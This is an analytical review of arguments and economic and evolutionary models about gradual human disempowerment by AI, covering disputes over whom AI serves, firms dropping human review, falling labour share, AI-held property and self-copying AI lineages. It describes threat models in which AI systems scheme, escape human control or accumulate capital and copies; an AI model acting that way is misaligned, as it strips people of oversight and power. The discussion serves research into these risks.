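Roger was least sure of the first assumption. He put the chance that AI able to replace humans would scheme against them at perhaps 20 per cent, and the chance that it would lie flagrantly without scheming at perhaps 10 per cent. But he argued that as long as all three assumptions hold, AI's human owners can find out what it is doing, and politicians can change any system whose results are obviously bad. Shareholders today know little about what their companies do, yet they still receive the profits. He asked for even a crude version of a plausible story of how the present world could end up with AI systems in power, instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

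One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the conditions failing completely. Companies, for example, do much of their harm without telling outright lies. AI systems without legal rights might still make most decisions in practice, because competition would favour letting them and oversight would be hard. The co-author expected the condition about rights to fail first.

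A legal proposal shows how that could begin. *How to Count AIs* (2026) recommends a type of corporation that AI systems would run and humans would own. Owners would not normally want an AI to spend company assets on its own aims, but the owner of a successful company might rationally offer the AI a salary by letting it use some of the assets as it liked. This private bargain would give the AI something close to property and leave the owner better off. AI systems would still be far from holding most of the world's wealth, and nobody in the exchange gave Roger the full story he had asked for.

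### Whom an AI serves

Kulveit, replying under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that people control large institutions in the way Davidson and Roger assume. He thinks the person nominally in charge of a state or big company often serves it more than they control it, and that institutions will align their AI systems with institutional interests. He argues that if the US government's AI systems served the government as a whole, officials would end up approving whatever the systems proposed, and no person would have real power. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which he expects both the state and the citizens to fight. As another example of someone nominally in charge, he cites the British king, in whose name officials still do a great deal, though other commenters dispute what the history of kings shows.

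Davidson asked in return why the people in office would not notice and change the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned with the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. An ordinary answer to the first question is that the law may not let officials intervene. Many countries forbid ministers to give orders to the central bank, so that nobody can lower interest rates to win an election. An AI running such a bank would be right to ignore the finance minister. Most people would call that good government, and legislators could still amend the law. Kulveit's worry becomes serious if most of the state works this way and nobody can in practice change the rules any more.

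Davidson's second question is harder for Kulveit to answer. An AI that served all of a state's purposes would have to serve its citizens' welfare too. Chin and colleagues describe a democracy as a system in which the people and the government constrain each other. Voters can remove a government that acts against their goals, and a government can limit what voters may say. An instruction to serve "the state" does not specify whether an AI should help the people or the government when they conflict, so that would depend on who wrote the detailed instructions.

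Some of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit says his argument holds if an aligned AI is one that "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He concedes that it fails if an aligned AI is one that does what humanity would want on full reflection. Davidson disagrees even under the weaker definition. If AI were aligned in that sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

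Kulveit (2025) had written about such exchanges in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a personal account of how people respond to the argument. Many answer a worry about one institution by relying on another. He calls this a shell game because the part that is supposed to keep humans in power is always somewhere else. He says others let their attention slide to more familiar dangers or leave the problem to future aligned AI.

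His answer to that last group is the most useful part of the essay. The AI that people are counting on to represent them faithfully will probably come from a powerful company or a government, and weaker AI systems will already have changed that institution's incentives. The process that sets the AI's goals therefore matters even if the AI follows them perfectly. As a reply to Davidson, however, the essay is incomplete. Davidson names the people he expects to stay in power rather than shifting the burden from one institution to another, so Kulveit would have to show how those people lose power.

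### Trading the future for the present

David Krueger, another of Kulveit's co-authors, suggested that leaders might give up power knowingly. A ruler or chief executive could accept a bargain in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI does as it pleases with everything he controls. Anyone who accepts gains an immediate advantage, so others must accept too or fall behind. Davidson replied that this still sounded like misalignment, since the leader could instead hand power to an AI that represented his interests. Krueger said it was not misalignment, because the leader faces a trade-off and chooses the present.

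In his discussion with Greenblatt, Krueger used a small model to illustrate the problem. Two teams of humans and AI compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A's humans tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible, while team B's humans give the same instruction but require that they stay in charge. Krueger predicted that team A would survive but its humans would no longer be in power.

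Greenblatt asked why team B's condition should put it at much of a disadvantage. If alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power in the same way as A's and let its humans decide later how to use what it gains. Keeping those humans alive takes a tiny fraction of the resources, so B wins almost half the time.

If alignment is not solved, B has to stop and work on it. Greenblatt supposed that B's lead over A could be anything from minus three months to plus three months, with every value equally likely, and that a month's delay gives B a 50 per cent chance of success. B then needs a lead of more than one month, so its chance of winning with humans in charge is

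2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6,

compared with 1/2 if it had not needed to stop. Greenblatt blamed this loss on team A's readiness to deploy misaligned AI, and said it was not really gradual disempowerment. He also thought that B would pay the alignment tax only once, whereas Krueger expects teams to go on paying it. The difference is large. If B had to win a second, independent race on the same terms, its chance would fall to 1/36.

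### Three obedient machines

The same pressure can arise without misalignment if human review is slow. Suppose three parcel companies share a market equally. Each has one owner and one perfectly obedient AI, which the owner has told to maximise market share. At first, human managers review the AI's decisions on prices, routes and contracts, and can overrule it. Review takes time, so a company that drops it wins customers from those that keep it. This table uses invented percentages to show how one owner's market share depends on whether she and her rivals keep human review.

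| Rivals that have dropped review | Her share if she keeps it | Her share if she drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33 | 50 |
| One | 25 | 40 |
| Both | 20 | 33 |

The owners care about control as well as market share. Suppose each of the three thinks that being able to overrule the AI is worth five points of share. If both rivals keep human review, an owner who drops it gets 50 points instead of 38 (33 for her share plus five for control). If both have dropped it, she gets 33 by dropping it too, instead of 25 by keeping it. Each owner does better by dropping review whatever the others do, so all three drop it. Each ends up with the same third of the market as before, but none of them can overrule the AI any more.

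Honest advice would not prevent this outcome. Each AI could predict it accurately, and each owner could believe the prediction and still drop review, because keeping it would only leave her behind. Some years later, the managers have retired, and the three systems sign contracts with each other faster than anyone can read them. Each owner wanted to run a bigger company, but her company is the same size and she no longer runs it, even though her AI never disobeyed her. *Who's in Charge?* makes a similar point about individuals, who can see clearly and act on their values but still live in a world that does not reflect those values.

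Greenblatt's objection applies here too, because the result depends on how much an owner loses by keeping control. If a monthly audit and the power to change the AI's instructions reduced her market share by only two points, an owner willing to give up five would keep them whatever her rivals did. Nobody knows how large the loss will be when AI systems run whole companies, though critics expect it to be small and Krueger expects it to be large.

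An enforceable agreement would also change the result. Suppose the owners all promise to keep review, and an inspector can fine a cheat the equivalent of 20 points of market share. An owner who drops review while the others keep it then ends up with 30 points instead of the 38 she would get by keeping it, so nobody drops it. Retaliation might work even without fines, as Davidson suggests. If one owner cheats and the others respond by dropping review for good, she gains about 12 points in the first year and loses five in each later year, so by the end of the fourth year she has lost more than she gained.

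The inspector would have to tell real review from a signature on a form. A fourth company that had promised nothing could enter the market and take customers from all three. A government could hold newcomers to the same promise, and would probably have to be involved anyway, since competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to compete less hard. Countries have no government above them to enforce such an agreement. Krueger adds that even parties who would all gain from cooperating may fail to agree, because there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains.

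Davidson is right that agreements are easier when there are few parties, but relying on few suppliers also creates a shared risk. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. If all three parcel companies rented their AI from the same developer, one flaw could make them fail together.

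### Whose goals count

Even if the agreement holds, it restores control only to the three owners. The AI systems never served the owners' drivers and customers, who had no part in the agreement. Davidson expects much the same for the whole world, with power held by those who own or command the machines. He and the other critics have a good case that these people would keep their power, provided that alignment works and keeping the final say requires little sacrifice, but their case does not extend to anyone else. Mowshowitz rejects even this limited version. He expects people to voluntarily give AI more and more power, although it is aligned with its user and developer, and thinks humans will probably not survive this for long.

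The argument still matters even if it needs some misalignment to work. One commenter on Davidson's notes observed that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if the economy still depended on people. Once it no longer did, people would lose that protection, and a flaw in AI that is survivable today might not be survivable then.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, questioned the paper by Kulveit and colleagues on different grounds. He asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial ethical standpoint, and compared it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people consider bad. But other people gained from that decline. If machines have no goals of their own, as some of the paper's critics say, nobody would gain what humans lost.

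## Economic models: wages, labour's share and who owns the machines

People can become less important to an economy while earning more than ever. The labour share is the fraction of national income that people receive for work, and the average wage equals that share multiplied by output per worker. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) uses this relation to explain how wages can rise while the labour share falls. If the share fell from 60 to 6 per cent while output per worker grew twentyfold, wages would double.

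Whether AI lowers both wages and labour's share of income depends partly on how readily companies can replace workers with it, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. In the model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share whenever this elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only when it is above about 3. The models most relevant to human irrelevance assume the extreme case, in which AI can do everything people do.

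### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, works through that case in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He starts with a list of every kind of work worth doing. People or computers can do each kind, so the amount that gets done is

X = L + Q / α,

where L is the human labour that goes into the task, Q is the compute that goes into it, and α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of human labour.

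Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do all of this work with compute, so α is finite for every task, though it can still be so high that hiring a person is cheaper. He assumes that compute keeps growing without limit. He includes physical work, which computers do by controlling machines, and he doubts that any job is safe merely because customers prefer a human. A patient might choose a human therapist over an ordinary chatbot, but perhaps not over a system that matched the world's best therapists and was available at any hour.

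Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if the economy needs ever more of it to keep growing, or if its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, advancing science, making decisions, policing and national defence. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow indefinitely without any more of it. He suggests that hospitality, literature, crafts and even the work of judges might be supplementary.

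Restrepo's main result is that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work. If people still did some of it, compute would keep growing while the number of people stayed about the same, so human work would become scarcer relative to machine work. Its price would rise until it passed the cost of using compute instead, however high that cost was, and companies would then automate it too. Economists often answer fears about automation with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, by which two countries gain from trade even if one is better at everything. People in Restrepo's model still have something to sell, but comparative advantage does not guarantee them any essential task.

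Once machines do some of every bottleneck task, a worker is worth the compute that she saves. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is now all the machine compute in the economy, H is human compute, meaning the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Before AGI, people and machines need each other, and more of one makes the other more valuable. Afterwards their contributions simply add up, and output grows as fast as compute does. Supplementary work that stays human adds a further amount, but a limited one.

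An invented economy shows how this affects pay. It has 100 workers and two kinds of work, paperwork and nursing. Its output is the square root of the product of the amounts of paperwork and nursing done. Without AI, half the workers do each job. Then AI becomes able to do one worker's paperwork with 1 unit of compute and one worker's nursing with 100 units. All the workers move into nursing, where they save the most compute.

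| Machine compute | Output | Wage per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
| 90,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 10% |
| 990,000 | 50,000 | 5 | 1% |

Wages rise tenfold and then stop rising, because a hospital that had to pay a nurse more than 5 would use 100 units of compute instead. If everyone stopped working, output would fall to nothing in the economy without AI, but by only 1 per cent in the economy with 990,000 units of compute. Restrepo concludes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, whereas in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

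People may keep supplementary jobs forever, but they will earn less than it would cost to automate the work, since otherwise companies would automate it. When Restrepo adds science to the model, machines also take over the bottlenecks in research, and technology then advances with the supply of compute instead of the number of scientists.

Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group end up earning at least as much as they did before AI, though individuals can still lose. Some workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive market, employers outside the zone would have to pay them at least what they could earn inside it, so total wages must be at least as high as in a world without AI. The argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If people in the zone also needed land and energy, they would have to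 outbid the AI economy for them, and Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails. He replies that wages and rents together would still rise, but the rents from land would go to its owners, so workers who own no land could still be worse off.

The transition to this economy could be smooth or abrupt. If companies know how to automate a job but lack the compute, they automate it gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but better algorithms are still needed, pay can jump in either direction, and it falls suddenly when AI learns the last task that only workers could do.

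### How much compute a worker is worth

Restrepo's result puts a ceiling on the labour share:

labour share ≤ human compute / (machine compute + human compute).

He uses estimates of the brain's computing capacity, which run from 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ flops up to 10¹⁸, as a stand-in for the compute needed to replace one person. At 10¹⁶ flops each, 8 billion people have a combined capacity of 8 × 10²⁵ flops. If machines had the same total capacity, the labour share could be at most 50 per cent. If they had a hundred times as much, it could be at most 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

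The world has far less compute than that. Restrepo puts the economy's peak capacity at 10²¹ flops. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives about 10²² flops for AI computing alone in 2025. From 10²² flops, compute would have to double about 13 times to match human compute and about 20 times to reach 100 times that level. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute might eventually reach 10⁵⁴ flops, which would leave workers with less than one part in 10²⁸ of all income.

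All of this depends on how much compute it takes to replace a worker. The table gives the ceiling for several amounts of compute. The smallest amount, 10¹³ flops, is the top of the range that Bara cites for a model like GPT-4 working on reasoning tasks.

| Flops to replace one worker | Ceiling with 10²² flops of machine compute | With 8 × 10²⁵ | With 8 × 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | over 99.9% | 99% | 50% |
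| 10¹⁶ | over 99.9% | 50% | 1% |
| 10¹⁵ | 99.9% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10¹³ | 89% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

With the same machines, workers could receive half of all income or a thousandth of it. Estimates of the brain's computing power do little to settle which, because a machine need not do a job the way a brain does. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that a computer needs one operation for a piece of arithmetic that probably takes a brain the equivalent of billions. Better algorithms would also reduce the number of operations needed over time.

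The ceiling applies only once AI can do all work and companies have enough compute to have automated every bottleneck, so it is not a forecast for the next few years either. Until then, people with scarce skills can earn much more than the cost of the compute that might one day replace them. The direction is more certain than the numbers, because if replacing a worker takes a finite amount of compute and total compute grows without limit, the ceiling falls towards zero whichever row of the table is right.

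### Why wages might rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh reach a gloomier result from similar assumptions. They rank tasks by the compute that a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do ever harder tasks over time, while only people can do the rest. Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work that only people can do, but it also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. The productivity effect is larger at first, so wages rise, but the crowding effect later outweighs it and wages fall.

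In one modelled example, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 per cent. Once machines can do 91 per cent of tasks, a worker earns no more than a machine. Human labour can therefore lose its scarcity value before machines can do every task.

Long-run wages depend on whether human work has a maximum difficulty. If it does, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there are always enough harder tasks, wages may rise forever, as long as investment in new capital keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh cite the brain's finite computing power as a reason to take the first possibility seriously.

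They also simulated several futures. When machines took over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grew by about 2 per cent a year and wages grew with it. When machines could do every task within 20 years, wages rose slightly and then collapsed, while the economy went on to grow by 18 per cent a year. When full automation took five years, wages collapsed after about three. In a mixed case, AI quickly took over many tasks but left a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapsed, then began to recover around the ninth year as investment made labour scarce again.

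These results conflict with Restrepo's less than they seem to. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after full automation is the same as the wage before any automation. Wages peak in between, and the collapse is the fall from that peak. Restrepo compares the final wage with the wage in a world with no machine compute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, that his assurance does not cover today's workers, because they live in a partly automated economy. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

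The models also differ in what holds automation back. On Restrepo's smooth path, compute is scarce, and companies automate the last of a worker's tasks only when her pay has reached the cost of the compute that would replace her. Korinek and Suh assume that machine ability advances at a pace that doesn't depend on the amount of capital. A worker may then be earning many times what a machine costs when one becomes able to do her job, and her pay can drop suddenly. Restrepo finds the same drop when he assumes that companies can't automate until the necessary algorithms are developed.

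Scarce materials make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh gave a fixed resource such as minerals a 10 per cent share of output in their model, wages peaked after about ten years, even though some tasks always remained for people. Societies could limit the fall in wages by reserving jobs such as priest and judge for humans, and enough of these jobs could keep wages growing. Slowing automation would also help workers, but the economy would lose a growing fraction of its potential output.

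### Physical work and human checking

Restrepo's conclusion would fail if some essential task always needed a person. Bara looks for such a task in physical work. Moravec's paradox is that machines often need far more compute for things people find easy, such as handling objects, than for things people find hard, such as mathematics. Bara says Restrepo overlooks this by assuming that every task needs the same amount of compute, but in Restrepo's model this amount, α, already varies from task to task. Bara adds the possibility that α is infinite for some essential physical task. Workers would then keep a fixed share of income however much compute there is, at least if mental and physical work combine in the way Bara assumes.

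Even a very high compute requirement only delays the replacement of human work if compute grows exponentially, as Bara's own example shows. Replacing an hour of mental work takes 10¹⁴ operations, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as many, and compute grows by about 22 per cent a year. Machines take over mental work after 11.5 years, and the labour share falls from 100 to 50 per cent. They take over physical work after 92 years, and the labour share falls to zero. If compute doubled every year instead, physical work would last about 27 years. The dates themselves mean little, because the example has only half a million full-time workers. If compute stopped growing, even a finite compute requirement could protect physical work indefinitely.

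Checking machines' work might be another job that always needs people. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, answer Restrepo directly and argue that humans "will indeed be missed". In their model, compute keeps lowering the cost of having AI do a task, but checking the result takes scarce human time. The cost of checking equals the checker's wage multiplied by the time mistakes take to show, divided by the checker's experience. A programmer learns within moments whether code runs, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment. AI could therefore make the investor's decisions cheaply long before anyone could afford to check them.

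Whether this rescues the labour share depends on whether humans must do the checking, and Catalini and colleagues assume in their equations that they must. They multiply the work that machines can do by the human checking and steering that goes with it, each raised to a power. If both powers are one half, a hundred times as much machine work with the same amount of checking gives ten times as much effective labour. With no human checking, output is zero, so people are essential in this model whatever AI learns to do. Restrepo instead assumes that compute can replace every kind of work, including checking. Catalini and colleagues concede part of his point, because they count a check as work for machines once it becomes measurable, like an automatic software test.

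Their account is also less reassuring for workers than their reply to Restrepo suggests. A company that skips the checking saves money at once and passes much of the risk on to everyone else, so companies may dismiss human checkers even if the economy suffers without them. They may also stop hiring the beginners who would have become experienced checkers. If companies use AI to check AI, the checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks.

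Thompson and colleagues suggest that compute may be unable to replace people in sport, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. They do not think this weakens Restrepo's argument much, because an economy could grow without limit by automating only some of its tasks, provided the others did not hold growth back. They object more strongly to his assumption that doubling compute and labour always doubles output. A shortage of rare minerals could prevent that, and people who grow richer do not simply buy more of the same things. Some people may also want creative or challenging work for its own sake, so automating it would take away something they value.

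They also doubt that compute will grow as Restrepo assumes. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. Graphics chips, on which most AI runs, kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. This objection is serious because the ceiling on the labour share stops falling if compute stops growing. They also cited a best AI score of 16 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules on which people average 62 per cent, as a sign that some abilities might need vastly more compute. Models released since then have scored far higher.

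### Living as owners

A falling labour share need not make anyone poor, because people could own compute and live on the income from it, much as many retired people live on their investments. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. Owners might keep control as well as income, since they can replace managers, sell their shares and decide what their machines are for. Davidson expects at least the largest owners to keep control with the help of loyal AI.

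Most people own too little for this to help them much. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel explain why unequal ownership has mattered less in the past than it might in future. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate equipment, the return on it falls and wages rise. Once robots can do the work, accumulating equipment no longer has this effect, and people's incomes depend on how much they own.

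Wealth is much less equal than income. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), Trammell and Patel put the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which do not contribute to building robots. Many of the start-ups with the most to gain from AI are private companies, in which small savers usually cannot invest directly.

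Wages currently offset some of the inequality in who owns capital. Suppose that everyone earns the same wage and the richest tenth own 90 per cent of capital. If wages make up 60 per cent of national income, the other nine-tenths receive 58 per cent of it, but if wages fall to 1 per cent, they receive about 11 per cent. That could still be a comfortable living in a much richer economy, but it would not give them much say over what the economy produces. Whole countries could be in the same position. Poor countries have been catching up by combining imported equipment with cheap labour, and Trammell and Patel expect this catching up to end when labour loses its value.

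Trammell and Patel conclude that a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks a very small tax would be enough to keep everyone in great comfort, if people could still enforce it. He is more troubled by Trammell and Patel's assumptions that people will still own most of the capital, that they can invest sensibly when machines are far cleverer than they are, and that someone will keep upholding their property rights.

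The last of these assumptions matters because a share in a data centre has value because courts and police will enforce it. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law among superintelligent machines to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. A milder possibility is that the state might lose interest in small owners for the same reasons it might lose interest in voters. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces labour also entrenches those who already have power. Kulveit's reply to Trammell and Patel, as Mowshowitz reports it, is that people's share of capital, their capacity for force and their control over the state would all shrink towards nothing. Ownership would then be a poor substitute for political influence, because owners need that influence to keep their property rights enforced.

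According to Mowshowitz, Guive Assadi proposes letting AI systems own property too, so that they have a stake in the legal system. Mowshowitz doubts that this would protect people for long. AI systems that earned the best returns would end up with nearly all the capital even if they respected everyone's rights. They could also agree to seize human property while respecting one another's, as people have often seized the property of wealthy groups that lacked power.

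### Owners who cannot follow what they own

Even without theft or heavy taxes, owners might lose their position through ordinary business. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares people to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the political system, but they lost their dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries without violence. The new wealth came from factories and railways instead of farmland, and industrialists who started with small loans grew richer than the landowners.

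Beren argues that nobody can follow the obvious strategy of buying a little of everything. Index funds hold established companies, while much of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones, which may need little outside money. Investors also cannot tell in advance exactly what each venture will be worth, so they cannot charge it the full value of the capital they provide. Whoever runs the venture therefore keeps some of the gain. If independent AI systems run it, they can save and invest their share.

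Beren argues that even a small leak of ownership to AI systems is enough to erode people's share of the economy. Suppose people start with everything and, in each round of growth, 1 per cent of what they own passes to AI systems. After n rounds people own 0.99ⁿ of the economy, which is half after 69 rounds and about a tenth after 230. Beren thinks established owners have historically captured less than half of new value. If people kept only half of their share in each round, they would own less than 1 per cent of the economy after seven. Their wealth could still grow as their share shrank. With a 1 per cent leak and an economy that doubled every round, it would almost double each round too.

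The calculation assumes that wealth passes only from people to AI systems. If AI systems also lost 1 per cent of their wealth to people in each round, perhaps by renting land from them, the human share would settle at a half. The calculation also assumes that AI systems can hold wealth at all. If they cannot, the wealth that some people lose goes to other people, as happened when industrialists overtook landowners. The history of the aristocracy is an example of one group of human owners replacing another, so it does not show that machines would replace human owners.

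Beren's point about managers applies no matter who holds the wealth. Shareholders already know much less about a company than the people who run it, and someone with a small stake in a thousand companies has little reason to study any of them. This gap in knowledge would widen if AI managers were smarter and faster than the owners and worked in industries that no human understood. Owners might keep their legal rights and dividends while the managers made every important decision, so people could permanently lose control well before they lost their wealth.

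This part of the dispute depends mainly on alignment, as it did for Davidson. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argued that people would probably keep most of the capital if they could build well-aligned AI as capable as any rival. The commenter compared this to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats held some share of the capital and the same share of industrialists and workers devoted themselves to making the aristocrats richer. On that assumption, owners would not need to understand their companies, because their agents would do so and act on their behalf.

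Others disputed the history. One commenter said that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, and another replied that most of the old landowning class has disappeared. Beren grants that many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did, with modern medicine and easy travel. He thinks people could likewise enjoy great abundance as their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. This would be relative disempowerment on a large scale, and the abundance would last only as long as AI systems did not compete with people for land and energy.

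Beren would prevent this by stopping anyone from creating AI populations that can replicate, trade and support themselves. He sees little commercial reason to build them, since customers want systems that do as they are told. One commenter thought this too hopeful, arguing that an employee who can pursue long-term goals is worth more than one who cannot, and that companies will want the same from AI. Beren himself expects some systems to stop serving human purposes eventually. He argues that in a large and varied enough population of AI systems, selection would favour those that copy themselves.

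## Evolutionary models: AI that can repair and copy itself

The idea that machines could evolve is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that people would one day be to machines what dogs and horses are to people. He thought people would probably be better off for it, because machines would treat them kindly. Machines could not exist, he reasoned, without people to feed them, repair them and build their successors.

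Butler wrote that machines would depend completely on people only until they could reproduce by themselves. He thought that day was remote, but he noticed that machines were already helping to make machines, and that people had every reason to encourage this. His letter ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once and arguing that, if this was impossible, people's servitude had already begun.

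Even while the condition holds, dependence protects people less than Butler suggested. Farmers depend on sheep but still slaughter them, because they need a flock rather than every sheep in it. Machines that depended on people would likewise need only enough people fit to do the work.

### Providing for the parts

Peter Haff, a Duke University geologist who trained as a physicist, described a more impersonal dependence of this sort. *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (Haff, 2014) treats the world's power grids, factories, farms, banks and governments as one system, the technosphere, and counts people among its parts. The system obtains energy and uses it to keep itself and its parts running. No one designed the whole system or controls it.

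Haff sets out six rules for how people and the technosphere affect each other. The first four explain why people have so little control. Large systems reach individuals only through things of human size, such as phones, bills and police officers. Most individuals cannot noticeably change a large system. People can deal directly only with things of roughly their own size, and nobody can control a system that behaves in more ways than they can respond to. The fifth rule, performance, is that most people must do some work that keeps the system going. The sixth, provision, is that the system must give most people the conditions they need to survive and do that work. Haff estimates that 999 in every 1,000 people owe their existence to technology, since the world's population was perhaps 10 million without it.

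The rule of provision resembles Butler's conjecture, but it covers people only as working parts. Haff compares the homeless and those too sick to work to "broken parts", which the system discards unless someone can make them useful again. Haff (2023) revises the rules in *Technosphere*, defining provision as whatever a system does to keep its parts supporting it, including compulsion. If machines did all the supporting work, neither version of the rule would require anyone to feed people.

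Haff based the rules on qualitative observation and admits they are less exact than laws of physics. They don't explain why governments pay to care for people who will never work again. They also leave little room for choice. *Why do we need social singularity?*, by contrast, borrows a comparison from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Haff does allow for exceptions such as Gandhi and Mandela, who changed large systems by opposing them. He thinks such leaders cannot create the conditions for their own success, which may come from a wider pressure such as political repression.

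### Serving people as insurance

Neither Butler nor Haff explains why a machine that helps people would do better than a rival that does not. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, who work on finance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, look for a reason in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). They adapt a model that Lo had used to study how natural selection shapes behaviour when everyone faces the same risk.

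These models start from the problem that helping people gives a family of AI systems no advantage over its rivals unless people reward that family in particular. If one family makes people healthier and richer, people can build more data centres, but rival systems will use those data centres too, without having helped.

Lo and Zhao think that people could do this after failures. Copies of an AI model share the same weights (the numbers it learned in training), and often the same software and data centres, so a single fault can disable all of them. Lo and Zhao call a group of copies with the same inherited behaviour a lineage. If people prefer to restore copies that have served them, service works like insurance, because it puts a lineage at a disadvantage in normal times but helps it recover after a failure. AI doesn't need to plan ahead or care about anyone for this to happen, since lineages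 whose behaviour makes them grow faster become more common.

Lo and Zhao call a copy "aligned" if it spends some of its resources on serving people, for example on public health, and "self-directed" if it spends them all on making more copies. Neither term refers to obedience, so a purchasing system that did exactly what its firm wanted would count as self-directed if the firm spent all the proceeds on more AI.

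An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how the insurance works. Nine periods in ten are normal, and in these each self-directed copy turns into 2 copies. Each serving copy turns into only 1.5, because it spends a quarter of its resources on people. In the tenth period there is a failure. Self-repair saves a tenth of all copies, and people restore the other nine-tenths of the serving copies but none of the self-directed ones. If a share f of the lineage serves people, each original copy has turned into

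(2 − 0.5f)⁹ × (0.1 + 0.9f)

copies after nine normal periods and one failure. The last column of the table shows what happens if self-repair improves from 0.1 to 0.8 and human repair still adds 0.9.

| Share of copies serving people | Growth in a normal period | Growth in a failure | Copies after ten periods | Copies after ten periods with better self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.10 | 51 | 410 |
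| 10% | 1.95 | 0.19 | 77 | 363 |
| 30% | 1.85 | 0.37 | 94 | 272 |
| 60% | 1.70 | 0.64 | 76 | 159 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 38 | 65 |

A self-directed copy multiplies by 1.81 on average across normal periods and failures, while a copy that serves people multiplies by 1.45. But growth compounds, and a lineage that shrinks to a tenth of its size must double more than three times to recover. The lineage therefore grows fastest when 30 per cent of its copies serve people, although with better self-repair it grows fastest when none do.

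When people never restore the wrong copies, Lo and Zhao's formula for the best share is

p/c − (1 − p) × a/h,

where p is the chance of a failure, c is the cost of service as a fraction of resources, a is self-repair and h is human repair. In the example this gives 0.1/0.25 − 0.9 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.3. Any negative result means zero.

The 30 per cent figure depends on copies of the same AI behaving differently. Lo and Zhao show that if every copy in a lineage made the same choice in each period, selection would favour either full service or none. In the example it would favour none, because 51 is more than 38. This is a serious limitation, since copies with identical weights may well behave alike.

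### How the insurance loses its value

Service benefits a copy only if people are more likely to restore copies that serve them than self-directed ones. Lo and Zhao define accuracy as the chance that people restore a serving copy, and assume that they restore a self-directed one with the remaining probability, so service brings no advantage at 50 per cent. In the example, accuracy must exceed about 82 per cent before any service is worthwhile, and this minimum rises as failures become rarer. It might be hard to reach, because people would have to judge which copies had benefited them, possibly during an emergency.

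Accuracy does not help if AI is too good at autonomous restoration (recovering from failures without human help). In the example, the best share reaches zero once self-repair rises to 0.4, less than half of what people provide. In one of Lo and Zhao's own cases, where failures occur in 2 per cent of periods and service uses a tenth of resources, selection favours no service once self-repair reaches about a fifth of human repair. In this model, the reason for kindness can disappear while people still do most of the repairs, whereas Butler expected kindness to last until machines could reproduce alone.

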